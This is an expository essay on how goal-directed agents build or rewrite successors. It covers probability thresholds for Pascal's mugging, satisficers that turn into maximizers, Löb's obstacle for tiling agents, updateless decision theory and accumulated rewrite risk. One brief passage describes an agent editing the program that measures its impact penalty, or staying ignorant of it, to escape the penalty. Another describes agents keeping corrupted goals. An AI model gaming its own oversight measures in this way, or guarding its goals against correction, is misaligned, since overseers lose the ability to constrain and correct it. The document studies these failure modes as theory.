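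Sometimes no threshold will make a short-sighted successor follow the original's plan. If the driver who ignores risks below 1 in 1,000 evaluates whole policies, its best plan is to overtake exactly ten times, each time with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash. A successor that judges each overtaking separately will overtake at every opportunity if its threshold is above 1 in 10,000, and never if its threshold is below that. With 10,000 opportunities ahead, the original should choose the lower threshold and give up the ten overtakings it wanted.

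### Copies that learn something new

Armstrong also considered successors that choose among complete policies, as the original does. Suppose the original must design them now, but they will act only after learning some fact X. He proved that if X is irrelevant to utility, the original can do no better than build copies of itself, although it may need to change how they break ties. He assumed that only the successors' decisions matter, not how they think.

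Suppose X is the result of a coin toss in a distant city. The original agent's best policy might be to do one thing if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. Since the coin affects nothing the agent cares about, the agent could toss its own coin and follow that instead. This policy gives the same chance of every level of utility, so it is just as good, and it doesn't depend on X. A copy that has learned X faces the same problem and will rank this policy equally high. If the copy follows the policy whichever way the distant coin landed, the original gets the result it wanted.

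Ties matter because two policies that are equally good separately may be worse in combination. Suppose a successor can have either 0.0015 units for certain or a free coupon with a 0.0015 chance of 1 unit. With ε at 0.001, both options are worth 0.0015. If the successor takes the coupon after heads and the sure gain after tails, the overall chance of winning the prize falls to 0.00075. This is below ε, so the original agent ignores the prize and values the combination at only about half as much as either option. The original therefore needs its successor to break such ties the same way whatever it learns about X.

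The theorem does not cover news that affects utility, such as whether the successor can buy the coupon in W4. Copying fails in that case. The original's best policy is to refuse the coupon, but a copy that chooses its policy afresh after receiving the offer gives the coupon a 0.0015 chance of winning and buys it. Armstrong does not discuss this case, but the result follows from his definitions. An agent that chooses a whole policy may therefore not want an exact copy of itself to choose again later.

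Doubling the copy's threshold to 2ε, to account for the offer having had only a half chance of arriving, does not solve this. The copy then correctly refuses in W4 and W7, but it also refuses in W5 and W6, where the original wants it to buy. A successor may receive the same offer in W4 and W5, a coupon with a 1.5ε chance of 1 unit. It should refuse in W4 and buy in W5, because in W5 it might have received the other coupon instead. To follow the original's policy, it has to remember the original probabilities and consider offers that it now knows it will not receive. Armstrong's design resembles updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. Giving the successor the original's policy to carry out would have the same effect.

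### A theorem about choosing successors

The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves that agents without this kind of memory can be reflectively stable only if they maximize expected utility. The post defines a "consequentialist" as an agent whose choice depends only on the ordered list of lotteries in front of it. This definition is broad enough to include an agent that always picks the first option, or one that picks the option whose average payoff is closest to 12.

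In the model, a leader chooses a successor, who will then face one of several situations. The leader knows how likely each situation is and what each candidate would do in it. Each candidate therefore amounts to a lottery, and the leader chooses among these lotteries as it would among any others. The leader is stable if, whenever some candidate would get the same results as the leader in every situation, it chooses such a candidate.

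An agent that ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in 1,000 will sometimes appoint a successor that chooses differently than it would. If the agent faces the choice directly, it takes a 0.0015 chance of 10,000 units over a sure 5. But if its successor will get that choice only when a coin lands heads, the chance of winning 10,000 units falls to 0.00075, which the agent ignores, so it appoints a successor that would take the 5 units.

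The main step of the proof shows why such reversals make an agent unstable. Suppose the leader picks lottery L₁ in one situation, where it could also have had L₁ + d. Here d is a shift of probability between outcomes, such as some chance moved from nothing to a large prize. In another situation it picks L₂, although it could have had L₂ − d, which is the opposite shift. Consider two ways of setting up the choice of successor, each with two equally likely situations:

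- The successor will face one of the situations just described. Candidate A acts as the leader would, so its overall lottery is (L₁ + L₂)/2. Candidate B picks L₁ in one situation and L₂ − d in the other, for an overall lottery of (L₁ + L₂ − d)/2. A stable leader must choose A.
- The successor will face either the situation with L₁ or one in which every action leads to L₂ − d. Candidate A picks L₁ + d when it can, so its overall lottery is again (L₁ + L₂)/2. Candidate B picks L₁, as the leader would, and its overall lottery is (L₁ + L₂ − d)/2. A stable leader must now choose B.

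The leader chooses between the same two lotteries both times, in the same order. Since it looks at nothing else, it must make the same choice both times, and one of those choices is unstable. A stable leader therefore never turns down a shift in one situation and its opposite in another. The rest of the proof uses geometry to show that the leader must always move as far as it can in a single direction. The coordinates of that direction are the utilities of the outcomes, and further directions break any ties.

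Unlike money-pump arguments, this theorem doesn't assume that agents dislike losing money. But it requires a leader to be stable for every possible set of situations and successors. An agent that will face only a few of these might keep its threshold without difficulty, as in W1 and W2. The theorem also assumes a finite number of outcomes, so there is always a best one. It therefore doesn't cover cases where a mugger's promises have no limit.

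The condition on what the leader may consider matters most for thresholds. Armstrong's agent violates it because it wants its successor to answer the same offer differently in W4 and W5. A resolute agent also violates it, because its choice depends on an earlier plan. An agent can therefore keep a threshold and be stable if its choices depend on more than its current options. The theorem's author concedes that real agents have to work out their lotteries rather than receive them ready-made, and hopes that something similar will apply to how they think.

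### Ways around the threshold

A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* thought that such an agent could in effect set its threshold to zero by creating an insurance company. The company would be another agent, supplied with something the successors value, that buys improbable rewards from them at about their expected value. A successor that ignores a 0.00075 chance of 1 unit would then have a reason to buy a coupon offering that chance, because it could immediately sell the coupon to the company for a certain 0.00075 units.

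If the company bought 10,000 such coupons, all unrelated, it could expect to win seven or eight times, and the chance of winning nothing would be about 0.06%. The company must value each coupon at its full expected utility, so it is a successor without a threshold. Whether the original would build it depends on the original's own rule.

The company's payments to the other successors only move utility between agents that work for the original, so the original is better off only if the company ends up holding coupons it wants. In W3, the original wants both coupons, and the company would be one way to get them. In W1, the original considers the only coupon worthless and would not build a company to buy it. Pascal's mugger is even less likely to benefit. If each mugger had an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, an agent would have to meet about 10 trillion of them to have a 1 in 1,000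 chance of meeting an honest one.

The example of the company shows that the original has to consider its successors together. If the original built the company to deal with many small chances and did not limit what it could buy, the company might also accept offers the original would have refused.

The same commenter claimed that, for any ε, the agent would benefit from building a successor with half the threshold, transferring all its resources to that successor and then destroying itself. If each successor did the same, the threshold would shrink toward zero. Someone replied that the new agent would take risks the old one would not.

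Suppose the threshold ε is 0.001, and the only offer ahead is a 0.00075 chance of 10,000 units for 1 unit. A successor with half the threshold would value the gamble at 7.5 units and accept. The original gives the prize no weight and counts only the loss of 1 unit, so it prefers not to build that successor. With two such offers, the combined chance of winning would be about 0.0015, which is above ε, and a short-sighted successor with half the threshold would serve the original well. Halving the threshold is therefore worthwhile in some worlds but not all. If the original can choose a whole policy itself, halving never improves the outcome by the original's own rule, because the successor can only carry out a policy that the original has already considered.

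### Discounting by an ordinary maximizer

An expected-utility maximizer may also want its successor to discount some probabilities if it expects the successor to estimate them badly. Russell's Pascal is in this position when he plans for tomorrow's muggers.

In the simplest case, a mugger is equally likely to have a 10⁻¹⁶ or a 10⁻²⁰ probability of being honest, and Pascal's guess about which is no better than chance. The odd advice was to refuse the mugger who seems more credible, because his offer is really worth 0.75 units, and pay the one who seems less credible, because his offer is really worth over 7,500. Once Pascal has guessed, either offer will look worth 1.5 units, so he will follow this advice only if he is bound to it or still remembers that his guesses are no better than chance.

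A threshold would have nearly the opposite effect. If Pascal told his successor to ignore probabilities below 10⁻¹⁸, the successor would accept the offer worth 0.75 units and refuse the one worth over 7,500.

Pascal objects that someone who knows his guesses are worthless shouldn't revise his estimate because of them. He should keep it at the average for all muggers, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger would then have to base his promise on that figure, and Pascal could accept every offer worth more than his wallet. His friend Arnauld replies that most people have some ability to judge character, so Pascal should let the mugger's appearance affect his estimate somewhat. Pascal may still adjust it by the wrong amount, so he has to plan for that error.

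Russell also describes a more realistic version, in which Pascal's errors vary continuously. Suppose the exponents of the true probabilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on −16 with a standard deviation of 2. Pascal's estimate of the exponent is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a standard deviation of 3. If his estimate has exponent e, the average true probability has an exponent of about

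−16 + (4/13) × (e + 16) + 3.19

The factor is 4/13 because Pascal's errors vary more than the true exponents, so he should move less than a third of the way from −16 toward his estimate. The 3.19 comes from averaging probabilities rather than exponents, since large probabilities contribute much more to an average than small ones. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost four times the middle value.

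Under this formula, Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ by about 9, but multiply an estimate of 10⁻¹² by about 2.6 and an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by about 900,000. Russell says that Pascal should divide the estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, but that figure requires the true exponents to center on −20 rather than −16. With the numbers as stated, Pascal should discount only estimates above about 4 × 10⁻¹². Planning for his errors raises his estimates below that point, which makes him easier to mug.

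Other kinds of error could justify heavier discounting. Suppose a successor's program will sometimes report a 1-in-2,000 chance of a prize, and 99 out of 100 of these reports will come from a fault when there is no prize. A gamble for 10,000 units will then look worth 5 units but really be worth 0.05. If it costs 1 unit, the original should tell its successor to refuse. But a gamble for a million units would really be worth 5, so the successor should accept it at the same price. The original could safely install a threshold if it knew that its successor would meet only the smaller prizes, but not if the prizes had no limit.

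Russell suggests that the same reasoning applies to donors choosing between a well-understood charitable project, such as mosquito nets, and a speculative one that might help far more people. Nobody is trying to exploit these donors, but they can still misjudge small probabilities. If they expect to overestimate these probabilities, they should plan to reduce their estimates of the expected benefits of long shots by some factor.

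Such a discount can be reflectively stable because the agent judges it by plain expected utility. A successor that understands how unreliable its estimates are will want to keep the discount. But if its estimates improve, it should change the discount, and if they become perfect, it should remove it.

### Which stable rule?

In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong proposed that researchers ask what stable design an unstable agent would turn into, whether that design would still have the properties they wanted, and whether they could build it directly, rather than dismiss the original design merely because it is unstable. He expected the stable design to depend on the agent's limits in memory, computing power and foresight, as well as on its preferences. An agent that cannot evaluate every policy might settle for a rough version of that design. Another might keep a record of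 its decisions and, when the record grew too long to consult, replace it with a utility function that roughly fitted them.

An agent with a threshold can become stable by writing the cap for its chosen policy into its successor's utility function. The successor could then maximize expected utility without remembering the original probabilities. This works in all seven worlds if the agent keeps only the upper cap. In W4, for instance, the best policy always yields zero, so the cap is zero and the successor gains nothing by buying the coupon. In W5 the cap is about 1, and the successor buys whichever coupon it can.

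The best policy in W4 is certain to yield zero, so both caps are zero. A successor that used the lower cap as well as the upper one would treat every outcome, including disasters, as equally good.

Even the upper cap can lead the successor away from the original plan when it has other options. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the agent can choose between two policies. One gives a 0.0015 chance of 10,000 units and otherwise nothing. The other gives a 0.0009 chance of 10,000 and otherwise 7. The agent values them at 15 and 7, so it chooses the one worth 15 and writes a cap of 10,000 into its successor. The successor counts the 0.0009 chance in full and values the other policy at

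0.0009 × 10,000 + 0.9991 × 7 ≈ 16

so it switches. This fits an early finding that Armstrong reports in *Closest stable alternative preferences*. An agent that almost maximizes expected u may turn into an expected-utility maximizer, but the function it then maximizes may not be u.

The meaning of a rule can also change even if its wording does not. *Consistent Plato* (Armstrong, 2015) describes this risk for an agent that is penalized for having too much impact on the world. The penalty depends on what a hypothetical, more powerful AI would believe about the agent's effects. If a real program somewhere represents that AI's beliefs, the agent might rewrite the program to reduce its penalty. It might also deliberately stay bad at predicting the penalty while improving its other predictions. Armstrong suggests that the penalty should refer to an ideal calculation, which the agent can estimate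 more accurately but cannot change.

A threshold could have the same weakness. If the rule ignores any risk that the program records as less likely than 1 in 1,000, the agent might remove a risk from its calculations by lowering the recorded number. If the rule instead uses the best estimate that the evidence allows, lowering the number will not help, and the agent has reason to make only edits that improve its estimates.

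### Satisficers

Armstrong had asked a similar question about satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a target and does not look for a better one. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9, a 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough. Satisficers might seem safer than maximizers, which would keep making paperclips for as long as they could.

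Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to improve itself might become a maximizer. A maximizer never has lower expected utility than a satisficer in the same situation, as long as nobody penalizes it for being one. If reaching its target takes a complicated strategy, it may be easier for the satisficer to become a maximizer and let the maximizer find the strategy.

One of his readers supplied a game show as an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, since they meet her target. Her expected total before the toss is therefore

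1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 9 = 8.5

which is too low. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will wait for the 10 paperclips and expect 9 on average. The rewrite meets her target and staying as she is does not, so she makes it.

Sally does not need to become a maximizer if she can choose a whole strategy and keep to it. She can decide before the toss to refuse the 9 paperclips, which also gives her an average of 9. If several strategies reach the target, she can still pick among them as a satisficer would. But if she cannot work out all her strategies in advance, she may become a maximizer as a precaution.

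Another reader objected that designers should put the limit inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond 9 add no utility. Sally's expected utility would then be 8.5 whether or not she waited for the 10 paperclips, so she would have no reason to change herself. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that this kind of agent is already an expected-utility maximizer, with bounded utility.

The two designs also treat tiny probabilities differently. A satisficer with a target of 9 would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. Satisficing expected utility therefore does not protect an agent against Pascal's mugger. An agent whose utility is capped at 9 paperclips would value the same gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and would much rather have 9 paperclips for certain.

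Armstrong's title is too strong for satisficers that can already reach their target. They have no need to change, although their rule doesn't forbid it. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, he claimed more broadly that satisficers could turn into agents with vastly different behavior, with almost no limit on the possibilities. Sally could replace herself with any program that would refuse the 9 paperclips and wait for the 10, whatever it did after the show.

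## Keeping a goal when the agent cannot fully predict its successor

In Armstrong's examples, the original agent knows exactly what each possible successor will do. The theorem about the realistic chess agent likewise assumes that the agent knows the effect of every rewrite. An agent that builds something more capable than itself can't have this knowledge, because if it could work out every choice its successor would make, it could already choose as well as the successor.

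A weak chess player who writes a strong chess program can't predict its moves. If she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can expect it to win, because she knows that it searches far ahead for winning positions. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this idea into the Vingean Principle, a requirement for theories of self-modification. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain in *Understanding Trust* (2025), an agent must be able to trust a successor because of its general properties, without knowing its choices in advance.

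In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the wider problem. Traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment and assume it can model that environment in full detail. A real agent is part of the world, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as another physical object.

### Rewriting only after a proof

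Schmidhuber's Gödel machine deals with this problem by requiring a proof before it changes its program. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its program, its environment and its utility function. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for a proof of a "target theorem", which states that switching now to a particular new program has higher expected utility than continuing with the present one. When the machine finds such a proof, it switches.

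If the machine keeps its current code, it continues searching and might find a better rewrite later, so it doesn't accept a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. It can even rewrite the part that searches for proofs. But it rejects every good rewrite that it can't prove is good, such as a faster method that has worked in every test but that nobody fully understands.

If the target theorem refers to plain expected utility, the machine will delete a probability threshold as soon as it can prove that doing so is an improvement.

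### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

In a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor that works the same way. They called agents that can do this "tiling" agents, because the same design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a child that follows the same rule. The parent would like to reason as follows:

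1. The child will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. Anything that T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the child takes will be safe.

The Vingean Principle requires this kind of trust, since the parent doesn't need to know which actions the child will take. The parent can establish the first step by reading the child's program. The second step is a problem because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. If a system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

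To see why, let P be the claim that opening a certain valve is safe, and assume that T can prove "if T proves P, then P". Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". The argument then runs:

1. If T proves S, it can also prove that it proves S, by checking the proof. These two results together give P, so T proves P.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
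3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Putting the two together, it proves "if T proves S, then P".
4. That statement is equivalent to S, so T has proved S.
5. By step 1, T therefore proves P.

This argument holds whether or not the valve is safe. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would also prove that every action is safe and that every action is unsafe, so its proofs would not show whether any action is safe. The parent therefore can't use T to show that a child relying on T is trustworthy.

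The parent could use a stronger system that can prove that everything T proves is true, and then approve a child that uses T. But that child could only approve a child of its own that uses a still weaker system. An agent that starts ten levels above the most basic system can approve ten generations this way, but each generation can prove less than the last, whereas self-improvement is supposed to make each one more capable.

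### Approving a successor that might fail to install

In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), the parent and child are points in a network of causes and effects. Each agent has one component that suggests actions together with proofs, and another that checks the proofs. A proof passes if it shows that the suggested action's expected utility is at least as high as that of a fallback policy. If no proof passes, the agent follows the fallback policy.

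To approve a child, the parent has to prove four things:

- The child will either follow its own fallback policy or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
- The child's fallback is at least as good as the parent's.
- The child's proof system can be trusted.
- The parent's action will actually install the child's program.

The parent can prove all this without knowing what the child will do. Löb's theorem still applies to the third item, so the child cannot simply use its parent's proof system.

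Soares then drops the requirement that installation is certain to succeed. The parent can include the chance of failure in its calculation. Suppose its own fallback is worth 10 units and the child's is worth 12, but installation fails one time in ten and leaves the parent with 4. Building the child is then worth at least

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.2

so the parent may go ahead. If a failure left it with −20, the total would be 8.8, and this argument would not justify building the child.

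After each thing the child might observe, its choice is at least as good as its fallback. The parent needs expected utility to conclude from this that the child is at least as good as the fallback overall. Expected utility is an average, and raising some of the numbers in an average can't lower it.

That conclusion doesn't follow for an agent with a probability threshold. In the coin example, a child that swaps its 5 units for the long shot after heads improves on its fallback and loses nothing after tails. Yet before the toss, its parent prefers the plan not to swap. So a parent with a threshold can't trust a child just because the child will choose well, by the same rule, in every situation.

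### Trust without proof

Demski and colleagues avoid Löb's theorem by using agents that reason with probabilities. They credit Armstrong with observing that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he did not show that such agents tile.

One approach divides an agent into moments, one for each decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later one. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are possible. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones whenever the available modifications could remove those properties. This definition of trust also applies between different agents, such as when a person is deciding whether to rely on an AI system's decisions, or when an AI system lets people correct it.

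A property rarely tiles by itself, because an argument that it will last usually relies on other properties that must last too. For example, whether an agent keeps its threshold depends on how it plans and what it remembers.

The agents in *Understanding Trust* follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

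Suppose the coin lands heads. Most decision theories tell the agent to refuse, since it can no longer gain anything by paying. But before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. The UDT agent pays. It has no need to bind itself in advance, because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, uses the agent's initial probabilities but chooses one action at a time, so the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, then red is worth 5q dollars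 and green is worth 10(1 − q). It presses red whenever q is above 2/3, so it can end up with $5 when it could have had $10. In 2010 Dai fixed this with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once and so presses green twice.

### The tiling theorems

An environment could make any agent want to change by rewarding change for its own sake. Demski and colleagues rule this out by assuming the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behavior it produces. A robot that rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron must do exactly as well as one that only pretends to and then behaves the same way. An environment that punished agents for being written in a particular programming language would be unfair.

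The theorem for UDT 1.1 is that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. This is because, for any policy that involves self-modification, some policy without it produces the same outward behavior, and by fairness the two are equally good.

UDT 1.0 needs a second assumption to rule out traps like the red button. Under this coordination assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, each action in that policy must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The button problem violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but an agent that expects to press red the other time thinks green is the worse action.

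With both assumptions, the proof is again short. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action in some situation. By fairness, a policy without self-modification is just as good overall. By coordination, the agent must then rate the action that this policy recommends in the situation at least as highly as the self-modifying one. Since the recommended action does not modify the agent, this contradicts the strict preference.

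Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with either theorem. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses everything in a single calculation, so it never really has to trust one decision when making another, and no powerful agent could realistically work that way. A UDT 1.0 agent does make separate decisions, but it trusts itself mostly because the coordination assumption says that it believes its own decisions are good. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

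They therefore prove a third theorem, in which the agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 but not what UDT 1.0 will recommend. Suppose a robot could rewrite this morning how it will respond to an alarm tonight. In outline, the argument is:

1. Forcing a particular response is worth the same as leaving the program alone and happening to respond that way.
2. No forced response can be better than the best response.
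3. The robot expects the response it works out tonight to be worth at least as much as the best response.
4. It knows that it will follow its decision procedure tonight, so leaving the program alone is at least as good as any rewrite.

The proof also needs a weaker coordination assumption, and it allows only rewrites that change a single response and don't trigger another rewrite. Demski and colleagues think they can relax these limits but probably not remove them. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

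They consider the third step too strong. If the best response the robot could commit to in the morning is worth 8 units, the robot has to expect at least 8 from tonight's choice without knowing what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, which comes close to violating the Vingean Principle.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if the robot's expectation falls short. If it expects only 7.5 from tonight's choice, the shortfall of 0.5 does not grow in the rest of the proof, so no rewrite can be better by more than 0.5. For the robot to trust itself completely in the long run, the shortfall has to shrink to zero as the robot learns, for every response that a rewrite could affect.

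### Which steps fail with a threshold

All three theorems concern agents that maximize expected utility. The first would also hold for an agent that applies a threshold to whole policies, if fairness meant that policies with the same outward behavior give the same probability of every level of utility. Two such policies would tie under tail truncation, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one that modifies the agent itself. This agrees with Armstrong's finding that an agent able to choose among complete policies has no reason to want a different rule.

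The second theorem fails because a threshold creates its own coordination problems. Armstrong's agent is offered two coupons whose chances of winning exceed the threshold only when combined. It prefers the policy of buying both, but if it judges each purchase separately and expects to refuse the other coupon, it refuses. It has the same problem as the agent that presses the red button, and it would want to be rewritten to buy both. An expected-utility maximizer would buy each coupon whatever it expected to do about the other.

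A threshold also makes it more dangerous to start with bad probabilities. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent with limited time to think may begin with almost arbitrary beliefs. This is a problem for a theory that tells the agent to do what it would have committed to at the start. Their example is a counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the payment depends on what the agent would have done after every series of tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay.

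In general, a UDT agent acts as if it had updated on its evidence unless its choice in one situation affects what happens in others. Suppose an agent initially assigns a one-in-a-million chance to its memory being faulty, and tests then raise that chance to one half. A UDT agent that maximizes plain expected utility would plan from the start to accept a loss of 1 unit in this case for a repair that prevents a loss of 100. The case's low initial probability reduces the weight of both losses in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the plan.

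An agent that applies a threshold of 1 in 100,000 to its whole policy ignores the entire case, including the cost of the repair. Only its tie-breaking rule gives it any reason to plan the repair. If it keeps to its initial plan, it cannot make up for the initial mistake even with better evidence.

### Agents that make small mistakes

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) start from Everitt and colleagues' model but allow the agent to be imperfect. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, with a discount factor γ. The imperfect optimizer may make choices whose expected utility falls short of the best available by up to a small amount, δ.

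They prove that if such an agent can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onward can be as large as

δ/γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which would mean losing everything. The loss can grow exponentially because a loss at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ as much when the agent judges it at the start. A disaster that is far enough away therefore fits within the small error the agent is allowed. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the limits are:

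| Step | Largest expected loss from then on, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 918 | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues show that losses can get almost this bad by describing an agent that keeps choosing a new policy for its next step. With these numbers, its policies earn the full 1 unit per step through step 917 and nothing from step 918 on. Discounted to the first step, that loss is less than 0.01 units, so the agent may accept it. With heavier discounting, the collapse can come sooner, at step 67 for γ = 0.9 and the same δ.

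An agent that cannot modify itself doesn't deteriorate in this way, because Tětek and colleagues assume that its choices stay within δ of the best at every later step as well. That assumption is reasonable for a program that plans with the same care each time. Self-modification is dangerous because a careful program can replace itself with a careless one. The agent may not be able to protect itself by taking its own imperfection into account, since it may make errors of the same size in that reasoning.

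How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care so little about step 918, they have lost almost nothing. If they added the discount factor only to make the calculations manageable, they may end up with an agent that no longer does anything they want. The bound describes the worst case, so a typical agent may deteriorate less, but keeping the initial error small does not guarantee good behavior later.

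Limited knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. Tětek and colleagues consider perfect optimizers with three kinds of mistaken knowledge:

- If the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.99, the agent can lose up to 2 units out of 100.
- If its probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to 0.0001, it can also lose about 2.
- If it uses a discount factor of 0.99 when the correct one is 0.999, it can lose about 867 units out of 1,000. It may give up everything after the first 69 steps for the sake of those steps, because they make up half the total by its own discounting.

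Some of these losses are large, but none grows as the agent modifies itself. The agent does the best it can by its slightly mistaken standard and rejects any successor that would do worse by that standard.

A probability threshold makes an agent an imperfect optimizer, but the agent overlooks improbable losses rather than distant ones. If it otherwise calculated exactly, it would reject the collapse at step 918 because that collapse is certain. Tětek and colleagues also give an example in which the first observation is of a rare kind with probability δ(1 − γ), or 1 in 10,000 with the numbers above. A successor that earns 1 unit per step after the common observation and nothing after the rare one loses up to 99 units in the rare case. The expected loss is 0.0099, just small enough for the imperfect optimizer to accept. An agent that ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 would not count the loss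 at all, and if utility had no limit, it would ignore a loss of any size at that probability.

### A million rewrites

In the model that Tětek and colleagues use, the agent may be wrong about the world, but a rewrite always changes its program as it intends. A real rewrite might damage the agent's goal by accident, and a threshold can hide that danger.

For example, an agent might ignore probabilities below 1 in 100,000 and be able to rewrite itself up to a million times. Each rewrite makes it slightly faster, which is worth 1 unit of utility, but has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of corrupting its utility function, a loss of 10 million units by its original standard. The expected loss from corruption is 10 units per rewrite, so an expected-utility maximizer would refuse. An agent that applies the threshold to each rewrite separately counts only the gain, so it accepts every one.

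If the risks are independent, they accumulate as they did for the driver who kept overtaking:

| Rewrites | Chance of a corrupted goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

(If the danger came instead from a single flaw in the tool that makes all the rewrites, the total risk might stay at one in a million.)

The corrupted agent will not repair the damage, because it has the same reason to protect its corrupted goal as the original agent had to protect the first one.

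The result changes if the agent applies the threshold to its whole policy and counts all corruptions as one outcome. Ten rewrites then have a combined risk just below 1 in 100,000, which the agent ignores. With eleven or more, the risk is large enough to count and outweighs the gain, so the best plan is to stop after ten, as it was for the driver.

Unlike the driver, this agent becomes a different program after each step. If the successor inherits the threshold but no record of earlier rewrites, it will plan ten more. Each later successor will do the same until all million rewrites have been made, with the same 63% risk as before. The successor therefore has to inherit the threshold and either the number of rewrites already made or the original plan.

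The original agent may not be able to predict which rewrites its more capable successors will want. It could give them a limit on total risk, 1 in 100,000 for all later versions together, and require each version to pass on whatever remains. A successor that learned to rewrite itself with a risk of only 1 in 100 million could make about 1,000 rewrites within the full limit. The original agent would trust its successors to keep to the limit, but would not need to know how they would use it.

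Applying the threshold to the whole policy makes the agent count the accumulated risk, but it may still decide the risk is worth taking. If a corrupted goal reduced utility by only 100,000 units, each rewrite would have an expected loss of 0.1 units, against a gain of 1. The agent would then plan to make all million rewrites and accept the 63% chance of losing its goal, as an expected-utility maximizer would.
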